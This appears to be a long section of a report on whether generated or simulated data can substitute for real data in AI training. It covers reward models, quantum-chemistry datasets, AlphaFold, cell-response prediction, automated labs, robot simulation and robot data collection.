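If practice on checkable problems also improved judgment, developers could use it to improve models on tasks whose answers can't be checked. Comparisons between existing models give only weak evidence of this. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested how well models choose between two ways to continue a long task, and compared the results with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. The scores were correlated across 11 models, but the 95% interval for the correlation ran from 0.04 to 0.89, so the connection could be very strong or almost absent. GPT-5.5 came second on the judgment test but eighth on SWE-bench Verified.

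Models are improving at work that only people can assess. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human evaluators judge an AI's work on a freelance project, such as an animation or an architectural drawing, to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index was released. The increase could equally be due to skills learned on checkable problems or to training on human work and feedback.

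*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations in a small controlled experiment. The researchers trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, each on 5,000 prompts. A verifier rewarded some copies by comparing their final answers with known ones. A reward model, trained on human preferences to score whole responses, rewarded others. The researchers then tested every copy on mathematics (MATH500), coding (HumanEval) and open-ended requests (AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard). The last two benchmarks measure how often another language model prefers the tested model's response to a reference model's.

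| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics carried over surprisingly well to conversation. It produced 71% of the improvement that training on conversation did on Arena-Hard, and 45% on AlpacaEval. Some of this improvement may have come from simply learning to answer requests, which the starting model did not yet do well.

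But the benefit soon levelled off. A similar model that other researchers trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard. Improving further required both open-ended prompts and the reward model. Skills also carried over from conversation to mathematics. The model trained on conversation never saw a reference answer, yet it did about as well on MATH500 as the one trained on mathematics and fell behind mainly on the hardest competition problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may recognise some correct reasoning.

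The experiment used small models, and a language model judged the open-ended responses, so the exact ceiling may differ for larger systems. The reward model learned from people's preferences, which no program can compute from rules, so it matters for the supply of data. Most of the gains in mathematics and coding appeared with 1,000 prompts, whereas open-ended responses kept improving as the researchers added more conversation data.

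## Laboratory science: generated data against measurements

A program can check a proof in seconds, but checking a result in the natural sciences often requires an experiment, which can take months. Scientists would like to replace some of these experiments with generated data. Whether this works depends largely on how they generate the data.

Suppose a chemist wants to know the melting point of a compound that nobody has made. A language model can estimate it from texts about similar compounds. It draws on more literature than any chemist could read, but it may get figures wrong, and that literature covers few failed experiments because people rarely publish them. A physics simulator can compute how the compound's atoms move as the temperature rises. This works even for compounds unlike any on record, but the equations are approximate, and the simulator can handle only a limited number of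 atoms for a limited time. A model trained on thousands of measured melting points will probably do well on compounds that resemble those in its training set and worse on others, and it will reproduce any consistent error in the measurements.

The language model mostly restates recorded facts, the simulator produces computable facts, and the model trained on measurements uses recorded facts to estimate unmeasured ones.

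### Chemistry by computation

Chemists know the quantum equations but can't solve them exactly for most molecules, because the solution depends on the positions of all the electrons at once. For ten electrons, on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, the solution takes 10³⁰ numbers to describe. Density functional theory (DFT) works instead with the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space. On the same grid, the density takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are.

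Physicists proved in the 1960s that the electron density determines a molecule's lowest possible energy. But nobody has a practical exact formula for one part of that energy, which arises from the way electrons avoid each other. Chemists use approximate formulas, called functionals, and have adjusted many of them to match measurements or more accurate calculations on small molecules.

*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million density functional theory (DFT) calculations by Meta and its academic partners. Each calculation gives the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on every atom. The arrangements cover 83 elements and include pieces of proteins, battery electrolytes and molecules in the middle of a reaction. The calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours, or about 750,000 years on a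 single processor core, mostly on Meta servers that would otherwise have been idle. No laboratory could measure the forces on individual atoms in so many arrangements.

Neural networks trained on these results predict energies and forces using a small fraction of the computing power DFT needs. Chemists usually want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). At room temperature, an error of that size in the energy difference between two forms of a molecule changes the predicted ratio of the two forms by a factor of about five. The table gives the average errors of the best and worst of nine models trained on the full dataset.

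| Energy difference | Best model (kcal/mol) | Worst model (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| Between two shapes of the same molecule | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Between a molecule with and without an extra proton | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Between a small molecule inside and outside a protein's pocket | 0.45 | 6.86 |
| Between molecules close together and far apart | 0.74 | 9.70 |
| Before and after gaining or losing an electron | 3.15 | 7.81 |
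| Between different arrangements of electron spins | 5.69 | 10.12 |

The models are excellent at comparing shapes but poor at predicting what happens when the number of electrons or their spins change. An error of 5.69 kcal/mol would make the predicted ratio wrong by a factor of about 15,000. Larger models cut the error for gaining or losing an electron by nearly half, but the error for spins by only about a quarter, so Levine and colleagues think scaling alone will not be enough. The large errors at long distances arise because many of the models do not directly connect atoms more than about 6 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A newer model has already reduced this error to 0.74.

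All these errors measure disagreement with DFT, so a model with no error in the table would still reproduce all of DFT's own mistakes. Levine and colleagues chose one of the most accurate functionals available, since the only consistently better ones would have taken too much computing power. DFT's errors are much larger for some materials. For example, La₂CuO₄, the parent compound of the first high-temperature superconductors, is an insulator, but the simplest functionals predict that it is a metal.

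Size is the other obstacle, because the computing power that DFT needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. A molecule ten times as large takes about 1,000 times as much. The largest arrangement in OMol25 has 350 atoms and the average has 50. To include proteins, the researchers kept only the pocket around a bound molecule. They took the pockets from structures that other scientists had measured, so even this computed dataset depends partly on laboratory work.

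Many quantities that laboratories measure also depend on more than one arrangement of atoms. How tightly a drug binds to a protein, for example, is an average over a vast number of positions of the drug, the protein and the surrounding water. Levine and colleagues instead tested the energy of single arrangements. The trained networks are fast enough to help compute the full average, but the result will contain both their own errors and those of DFT.

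### How AlphaFold learned from its own predictions

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that simulating the physical forces in a protein has proved impractical even for proteins of moderate size. They trained their program, AlphaFold 2, on measurements instead. Scientists had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, each of which took months or years, but knew the amino-acid sequences of billions. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and from related sequences in other organisms, which help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution.

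In a 2020 contest to predict protein structures that had not yet been released, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

The developers achieved this partly by training on predicted structures. They trained a network on measured structures, used it to predict the shapes of 355,993 more proteins, and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the measurements. The new network had to learn to predict the same shapes from less evidence, because it was given only a sample of the related sequences the first network had used for each protein, and often only part of the protein itself.

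Jumper and colleagues write that this "considerably improves" accuracy. *SimpleFold* (2025) reports results for a similar procedure with a simpler network of 700 million parameters. The score, GDT-TS, is roughly the percentage of amino acids the model places close to their measured positions. The two test sets contain 70 and 183 proteins.

| Training data | CASP14 | CAMEO22 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured structures | 50.1 | 72.6 |
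| With the model's own predictions, one round | 55.6 | 74.1 |
| With the model's own predictions, two rounds | 56.5 | 74.9 |
| With predictions from AlphaFold 2 and another model | 59.1 | 78.8 |

The first round raised the scores by 5.5 and 1.5 points. The second added less than one point on each test, which could be chance with so few proteins. Predictions from stronger models helped more than either round, as one would expect, since those models had learned more from the available data.

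The gain is consistent with the data processing inequality because the extra sequences are natural data. They came from sequencing the genes of real organisms, and they carry evidence about protein shape. When Jumper and colleagues withheld two large sequence collections from AlphaFold 2 as it made its predictions, its score in the contest fell by 6.1 points. Withholding either collection alone lowered the score by less than one point, because the two overlap heavily.

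Discarding AlphaFold 2's low-confidence predictions also matters because it removes many of the bad ones, much as a verifier would, without a new experiment for each protein. On 10,795 protein chains measured after the training data cutoff, the model's estimate of its own accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with its actual accuracy.

*SeedFold* (2025) took the method much further, using 26.5 million training structures, 147 times the number of measured ones. Nearly all were AlphaFold 2 predictions. But half of the examples drawn during training were measured structures, so each measured structure appeared on average about 146 times as often as each predicted one.

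Predicted structures can't correct a bias in the measurements used to train the model. Jumper and colleagues explain that AlphaFold produces the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. AlphaFold is much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other kinds of protein chains. Generating millions more predictions would repeat that weakness.

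### Predicting how cells respond

Cells have been much harder to predict than single proteins. Biologists often switch a gene on or off and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so testing every pair would take some 200 million experiments. An accurate model could replace most of them. Several groups have trained large neural networks to predict these changes, using measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells.

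Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five such networks and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple formulas. One test used an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in human leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simplest competitor just added the separate effects:

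activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

If a gene's activity on a logarithmic scale is normally 5, rises to 6 with A alone and rises to 7 with B alone, the formula predicts 8 with both. The formula uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

Biologists are most interested in cases where this formula fails, because these failures show that two genes interact. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found about 5,000 such cases among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. None of the models identified these cases better than a formula that always predicts no change. The models rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and were seldom right when they did.

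In another test, the models predicted the effect of switching off genes that no training experiment had switched off. None consistently did better than predicting the average effect of the genes in the training set. One simple linear model did consistently beat all the others after learning from experiments that switched off genes in a different type of cell. Learning from large collections of ordinary cells helped only a little, probably because such collections show which genes are active together but seldom which gene causes the other to change.

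The comparison used only four datasets, all from laboratory-grown cell lines, but other groups reached similar conclusions. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) at Pfizer also found, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models. In *Systema*, simple averages performed about as well as three established models on ten datasets.

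*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a 2025 preprint, argues that deep learning's negative results come largely from how accuracy is measured. Most genes barely respond to a given change, so predicting the same average response for every experiment can earn a good score. *Diversity by Design* (2025) makes the same case. It gives more weight to genes that respond and places each score on a scale between a poor reference prediction and a good one. The first paper's journal version, cited in *VCBench* (2026), has a more cautious title, saying that the models "can" outperform simple methods.

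However, changing the measure doesn't always favour deep learning. General differences between altered and unaltered cells can inflate a common score, according to slides from EMBL (2025), a European biology laboratory where Huber works. The models may then get credit for recognising that a cell has been altered, regardless of which gene was involved.

The dispute continued in 2026. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a method without neural networks did at least as well as the deep-learning models on four datasets. The task was a related one, predicting how an untested group of cells will respond to a known stimulus. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing measures that suit the intended use. *AmbiModBench* (2026) cites the Virtual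 Cell Challenge 2026, a new public contest to predict responses in unfamiliar cell types.

Whichever measure is right, a developer would gain little by generating training data with these models today. If their predictions are close to the average response, a model trained on them will learn that average, which anyone can calculate from the original experiments. The generated data would mostly lack the interactions that make new experiments worth running.

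### Predicting results before publication

A general-purpose language model has access to much more of the scientific literature than a specialised cell model. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough to predict experimental results by giving 15 language models 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question described the set-up and the measurements and asked for the outcome, as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation. Human experts answered the same questions for comparison.

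To keep the models from recalling the answers, the researchers used only papers published after 31 March 2025, which they say is later than the models' training data. They also excluded simulations and purely theoretical work. Experts spent 7,380 hours choosing, writing and checking the questions.

The models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, compared with about 20% for the experts. Questions that required a number were generally the hardest. Accuracy rose by about 3 points when experts supplied relevant findings from earlier papers, but it often fell when the models wrote their own background notes, because the notes introduced misleading assumptions or irrelevant details.

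The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could predict an outcome. They were correct about 80% of the time when they considered an outcome highly predictable without running the experiment, and about 5% of the time when they considered it unpredictable. The models were correct about 20% of the time regardless of their confidence.

This makes the models' predictions much harder to use as training data than AlphaFold's. If a model with 26% accuracy generated 1,000 experimental results, about 740 would be wrong. If we kept only the 200 it was most confident in, about three quarters of those would still be wrong, whereas AlphaFold's developers could remove many bad structures by filtering on confidence.

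The newest models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, so current models may do better. Testing current models fairly would require new questions, since they may have trained on the papers the old questions are based on. Some results may also have leaked earlier through conference talks or abstracts, but that would have raised the tested models' scores, so leaks can't explain the low scores.

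A perfect score is probably impossible, because a written description leaves out details that can affect the outcome, such as the purity of a chemical or the condition of the cells. The experts scored low overall but were accurate on the outcomes they considered predictable, which suggests that many of the questions could not be answered reliably from the description alone.

### What automated laboratories are for

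Several organisations are building laboratories in which AI systems choose experiments and robots carry them out. Periodic Labs, founded by Liam Fedus and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk in 2025, wants to use such laboratories to discover a high-temperature superconductor. According to Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* (2025), the company's founders say that leading AI models have already used up the internet's text, which they put at about 10 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's estimate is far higher, at 300 trillion, but the company's case for measurement doesn't depend on the figure. The founders also say that each experiment can produce gigabytes of data "that exists nowhere else", including results from failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish.

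The missing failures are a problem for a model trained on papers. Suppose that 50 papers report making a material at 900°C and none mention 700°C. The model can't tell whether 700°C fails or nobody has tried it. Adding more rewrites of the 50 papers won't help, but an afternoon of furnace tests at 700°C might.

Measurement errors are another reason to collect new data. Formation enthalpy is the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements, and it helps determine whether a material is stable. *Investing in Periodic Labs*, by the venture capital firm a16z, gives it as an example of a property whose published values are too noisy to train sufficiently accurate models. A single laboratory could reduce the variation by measuring every sample in the same way, but a badly calibrated instrument would then bias all the data. The firm has invested in Periodic, so it has an interest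 in this argument, but anyone could check the claim about noise by comparing published values for the same compound.

Most published results so far concern how to run experiments. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026) describes a system that sets up X-ray experiments, runs them and changes its approach as results come in. Arun Bansil's team at Northeastern University developed the system and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. PNNL, a US national laboratory, developed AutoLabs for work on battery materials (PNNL, 2026). AutoLabs translates a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot, which can otherwise take scientists and engineers weeks. Both systems could make measurements easier to obtain, but neither result establishes how much training on those measurements would improve a model.

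Automated laboratories also use computation. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* attributes the speed of the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory partly to its connection to the laboratory's supercomputing centre.

An AI scientist can practise some of its skills in simulation. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe systems that form a hypothesis, design and run an experiment, process the results and begin again. Their employer, the British research agency ARIA, tests one such system, Albert, in virtual worlds with hidden rules, giving it three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to work out a theory. ARIA's *An AI Scientist benchmark* (2026) emphasises that these worlds are not real laboratories and that the results concern how the system searches for an explanation. Like the fictional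 worlds in which the Qwen Team trained search agents, Albert's worlds offer practice in investigating but no new facts.

### Language models that run physics simulators

A language model that can write and run a DFT calculation can compute a molecule's energy instead of guessing it. *Periodic Labs*, a company profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, says language-model tools can already propose hypotheses, run quantum-mechanical calculations and interpret the results. If so, the poor scores in SciPredict understate what such systems can do in fields with good simulators. A model could choose useful molecules, compute their properties and train a fast network on the results, much as the OMol25 researchers did. With enough computing power, it could produce correct data that isn't in any paper.

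It could also improve the simulators. A better functional would follow from equations that physicists already know, and it could be tested against more exact calculations on small molecules, without a laboratory. Computing power and ingenuity alone may therefore be enough to fix some of the current errors in computational chemistry.

But a calculation can finish without errors and still give the wrong answer. To simulate many compounds that contain metals, a chemist first has to find which arrangement of electron spins has the lowest energy. A language model that picks the wrong one will get a precise number and no error message. It can catch some mistakes by trying several arrangements or functionals, but if all the functionals share a flaw, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. A measurement can reveal the flaw because it doesn't depend on the functionals.

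The problem of size also remains whichever simulator is used. A human cell contains roughly 100 trillion atoms. If the computing power needed for DFT kept growing with the cube of a system's size, one calculation on a whole cell would take about 10³⁴ times as much computing power as the largest calculation in OMol25. Biologists therefore use much simpler models of cells, and they need experiments to find out which genes affect which others. A language model could write such a simulator in minutes, but without those experiments it would have to guess the simulator's numbers.

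Materials fall somewhere in between. DFT can help predict whether a crystal would be stable, but whether a recipe produces it also depends on factors such as the size of the powder grains and how evenly the furnace heats them. Çubuk led the materials-discovery work behind GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that used DFT and neural networks to predict millions of new crystals. Periodic nevertheless built its first laboratory around powder synthesis, a cheap way to make many of these materials and check which predictions are right.

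## Robots and vehicles: simulation against recorded experience

The mechanics of a robot lifting a cup are much simpler than quantum chemistry, and engineers have simulated such motions for decades. Simulation now works very well for teaching robots to walk, but less reliably for teaching them to handle objects, especially soft ones. Language models can't correct this weakness using text, because people seldom write down what their hands do.

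### What text leaves out

A robot's policy is usually a neural network that turns camera images and joint readings into motor commands. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that receives 22 joint positions and three wheel speeds 30 times a second. Folding clothes for two minutes therefore takes 90,000 numbers, none of which are specified by the instruction "fold the clothes".

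The right numbers depend on exact shapes, timing, friction and force. Suppose that a gripper holds a 300-gram glass between two fingers. Friction can support at most μ times the force that presses two surfaces together, where μ is the coefficient of friction. Each finger must therefore press with a force of at least

weight / 2μ

The grip force needed is 1.8 newtons if the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.8, but 7.4 newtons if the glass is wet and μ is only 0.2. A person feels the glass begin to slip and grips harder, usually without thinking. No text gives the friction of this particular wet glass, which is unknown until someone touches it. Ken Goldberg writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

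### Physics simulators and domain randomization

A physics simulator advances a scene in very short time steps. At each step it adds up the forces on every object from gravity, motors and contacts, then updates the object's motion:

new velocity = old velocity + (force / mass) × time step

new position = old position + new velocity × time step

A computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once, so a policy gets years of practice in hours. The 2025 paper *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* reports taking 15 minutes to train humanoid robots to walk at a commanded speed.

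The simulator needs a value for every mass, friction coefficient and motor strength, and engineers rarely know these exactly. Domain randomization therefore varies the values between simulated runs, over a range wide enough to include the real ones. In *CTBC* (2025), which trained a two-legged robot on wheels to climb obstacles without seeing them, the friction coefficient varied from 0.2 to 1.6, the payload from −0.5 to 2 kg and the delay before a command took effect from 0 to 20 milliseconds. The simulator also pushed the robot every eight seconds. The policy has to learn movements that work throughout the range, or infer the conditions from how the robot's body responds.

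The same method prepares a robot for unfamiliar images. *VLK* (2026) tested a simulated humanoid's walking under changing light and camera positions. The policy succeeded 41% of the time after training without such changes, 48% with varied camera positions, 87% with varied lighting and 90% with both.

Randomization only covers the differences an engineer thinks to include. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid learned to walk with stiff ankles, which caused no trouble on simulated ground, but the real robot often stumbled when its foot landed at an unusual angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding rough terrain to the simulation. Wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious. If friction could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1.6, a gripper that could not sense slipping would have to squeeze every glass with 7.4 newtons, which is eight times what the least slippery glass needs and might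 crush a paper cup.

### Walking compared with handling objects

Goldberg considers simulated data good enough for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. Walking probably transfers well because it involves only a few contacts between a well-measured body and fairly firm ground, and each step can correct the error of the last. *AGILE* (2026) transferred five humanoid skills, including standing up and dancing, from simulation to real robots. The main problems were inaccurate models of motors and contact. The researchers judged the final results from demonstrations instead of measuring them.

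Ordinary domain randomization can fail on a soft floor. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) disturbs the forces at a simulated robot's joints during training, so that the policy has to cope with errors that no single physical setting describes. Policies trained this way succeeded in 99.7% and 98.4% of trials in two simulated tests. On a real gym mat 6 cm thick, the robot fell with every policy trained using ordinary domain randomization and stayed up with every policy trained using the new method.

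Simulation can also teach a robot to handle rigid objects. *HuGo* (2026) had language models write programs to control a humanoid, then took the programs that did best in simulation and ran each one 15 times on a real robot. The best of these succeeded in 93.3% of attempts at one task and 66.7% at another, close to their simulated rates. Some of the others did worse on the real robot than in simulation, mainly because contact and small movements differed between the two.

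*Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated demonstrations with real ones. The researchers scanned a scene with a smartphone, rebuilt it in a simulator and had people steer a simulated humanoid through 45 demonstrations of three long tasks. A program adapted these to new positions, ran them in the simulator and kept only the successful attempts, which gave 4,800 demonstrations. On the real robot, policies trained only on simulated demonstrations completed the whole task in an average of 66.7% of attempts, 20 percentage points more than policies trained on real demonstrations under matched conditions. In five further tests with changed conditions, overall success on the real robot rose from 23% to 69% without additional real demonstrations. The researchers also produced simulated demonstrations 1.8 times as fast as they could collect real ones.

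Cloth is much harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a cup, whereas a simulated shirt is made of many small triangles, and it can fold in countless ways and press against itself. *FabricBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that many simulators avoid the problem by attaching the cloth to the gripper when it closes nearby. A policy trained this way doesn't learn how firmly to pinch the cloth.

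Simulators that do compute friction often use a formula under which cloth creeps through the gripper at a speed of

v = ε × (1 − √(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the load as a fraction of the maximum that friction can hold, and ε is a speed set by the programmer. At half the maximum load, real cloth would stay still, but simulated cloth slips at 0.29ε. Developers can slow this slipping by raising μ, but friction on cloth wrapped around a finger increases by a factor of e^(μθ), where θ is the angle of the wrap. For a half turn, raising μ from 0.5 to 1.5 increases this factor from 5 to 111, and the cloth may stick when the gripper opens.

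Hu and colleagues built a simulator without this creep. It correctly grasped, held and released cloth in all 45 trials, while the existing set-ups they tested failed every time. They then trained six policies on 200 simulated demonstrations per task. In simulation, the best policy averaged 77% across six tasks, but none exceeded 36% at folding a T-shirt. Flattening the most crumpled T-shirts succeeded only 6–14% of the time. When they ran one policy on a real robot, the six tasks had nearly the same order of difficulty as in simulation (a rank correlation of 0.94, as happens when two neighbouring tasks swap places). The simulator is therefore useful for comparing tasks, but its success rates may still differ from those on a real robot.

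Other groups have found similar faults. *SimWeaver* (2026) shows one widely used simulator failing to grasp a garment and another letting cloth pass through a solid object. Policies trained in simulation can still transfer to real cloth for simple folds. *Instant-Fold* (2026) trained a policy in simulation that folded eight unfamiliar real garments. Some attempts failed because the simulated physics differed from the real physics, and others because the robot's arms blocked the camera.

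### Video models as simulators

A video world model predicts what a camera would see after an action. It learns from recordings how things look and move, so nobody has to write equations or measure friction. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and NVIDIA's Cosmos are general-purpose models of this type.

Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3 to simulate driving for its robot taxis. The model generates camera images and matching lidar data (laser distance measurements). One simulation starts from a real event and continues with generated images as the car evades a vehicle coming the wrong way. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also mentions simulations of elephants and tornadoes. A Waymo spokeswoman quoted by TTNews said that older simulators were limited by what cars had recorded on the road, while this one can explore situations "that were never directly observed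 by our fleet".

This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because Genie 3 learned from a vast collection of other videos. Those videos can show how an elephant walks, but they are less informative about how a particular car brakes on a hail-covered road. Driving probably suits video models better than handling objects does, because a car should touch only the road.

Most recordings used to train robots show successful attempts, according to *机器人运动会散场后，自变量给机器人建了一座虚拟训练场* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. A model trained on recordings in which an object nearly always rises after the gripper closes may learn that closing the gripper is enough to lift it. Some models also produce good images that don't reflect the robot's actions, or let objects drift out of place over time. The article describes WALL-SS, a Chinese model built to avoid these faults. It can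 simulate tasks such as pouring water for 60 seconds, and policies that did well in it often did well on real robots too.

### Training a robot on generated video

In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) used video models to generate training data for real robots. They first trained a video model further on recordings of a particular robot. Given a starting image and an instruction, such as to fold a towel, the model then generated a video of the robot doing the task. Since a video contains no motor commands, another network estimated them from the changes between frames. The researchers then trained a policy on an equal mix of generated and real recordings. The table shows average success rates on the real robots.

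| Robot | Tasks | Real recordings per task | Generated videos per task | Real data only | With generated video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid | 4 | 10 (25 for folding) | 300 | 37% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm | 3 | 10 | 100 | 23% | 37% |
| SO-100 arm | 2 | 10 or 13 | 40 or 50 | 21% | 45.5% |

The tasks included some that are hard to simulate with equations, such as wiping up liquid and scooping sweets.

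The researchers also used generated video to teach the humanoid new behaviours. They trained the video model on 2,884 recordings in which the robot only picked things up and put them down, then generated 50 videos for each of 14 other behaviours, such as ironing a shirt and watering flowers. A policy trained only on these videos scored 43.2% on average, compared with 11.2% for one trained on the original recordings. Both figures include partial credit, such as for picking up a bottle without pouring from it. In unfamiliar surroundings, the generated videos raised success from zero to 28.5%.

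The new skills came from combining two kinds of natural data. The video model was originally trained on videos of many activities, and the robot recordings showed how this robot's arms move. The method still needed those recordings and a lot of computing power. Generating 240,000 examples for a separate simulated test took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics chips, or about 20 minutes of one chip's time per example.

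Jang and colleagues also tested whether the videos obeyed physics, using other AI models as judges. Before training on robot recordings, Cosmos scored 23 to 32 out of 100, and three other video models scored between 0 and 7. Afterward, Cosmos scored 59 to 73. Video models that scored higher on physics and on following instructions also tended to produce better policies, so the scores measure something useful. But the judges sometimes made mistakes, and a video can look right without showing how hard the gripper pressed.

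A later method, *RoboDream* (2026), reduces one source of error by computing the robot's motion first, so the arm's movements are always possible for the real robot. A video model then adds the objects and surroundings, but it still has to predict how the objects respond.

### How much experience robots have recorded

Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that language models began with an enormous stock of public text, but robots have nothing comparable. Developers often collect data by teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through a task. This produces the exact commands the robot needs, but every recording requires a robot and an operator, who often can't feel what the robot touches.

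Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. In August 2025, the largest reported teleoperation dataset contained about one year of data. He concludes that collecting as much teleoperation data at that rate would take 100,000 years.

Faster collection methods have already exceeded the rate in this estimate. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings, about 31 years, with over 10,000 hours added each week. By April 2026 the company had half a million hours, or 57 years. The recordings come mainly from devices that people wear while working, so they show human movements but not robot commands. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years, or about 11 if the rate doubled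 annually. Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models do.

Several studies have measured how performance grows with recorded experience. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) and *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trained models first on video from wearable cameras, then on robot data. Xu and colleagues used teleoperation. Generalist compared GEN-0 with a model of the same type that had no initial training on human movements.

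| Study | Recorded experience | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 30, 120 and 160 hours of teleoperation | Folded clothes in 34%, 84% and 82% of attempts |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 and 20,000 hours of human video | Average completion score of 0.30 and 0.71 |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 0, 100 and 10,000 hours of human video | 69.5%, 71.2% and 80.0% success in simulated tests |
| Generalist | 0 and 270,000 hours of human movements | 19% and 64% average success on three tasks |

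Zheng and colleagues found that the error in predicting human hand movements fell in proportion to the logarithm of the hours of video:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. The formula would give zero error at about 3 million hours, so the curve must flatten before then. The model still needed robot data as well as human video, since most tasks used 100 robot demonstrations each. It then had extra training on matched human and robot recordings, with only 4 hours from robots. After that, it learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with 88% success.

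Adding more recordings stops helping when they don't contain the situations in which a robot fails. Xu and colleagues saw no gain in folding after 120 hours of demonstrations. In another experiment, people took over whenever the robot got into trouble, and the researchers added these corrections to the training data. Three rounds of this raised success from 58% to 93%. An expert's demonstrations rarely include the robot's own mistakes. Similarly, a simulator trained on records from a strong software agent was poorly prepared to simulate a weaker agent's environment.

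*Teach and Grow* (2026) reports that new objects and environments often help more than additional recordings of the same conditions. According to *Mind to Hand* (2025), a scaling law developed for repeated text also predicts the diminishing value of repeated robot data. Precise tasks may need far more data than rough ones. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that the logarithm of the number of demonstrations needed is proportional to 1/(P − c), where P is the permitted error and c is a limit set by the system. If c is 1 mm and tightening P from 3 mm to 2 mm takes ten times as many demonstrations, tightening it further to 1.5 mm multiplies the number by another hundred.

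### Whether simulation or collection will close the gap

Generalist said in 2025 that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Its next model, GEN-1, averaged 99% on three tasks where GEN-0 had averaged 64%, using about an hour of robot data for each task. It also folded T-shirts 86 times in a row without help. These are the company's own figures. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the data, because GEN-1 combined more data with reinforcement learning and other new methods. In August 2026, according to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, the company's GEN-1.5 could attempt a new task after one human demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds.

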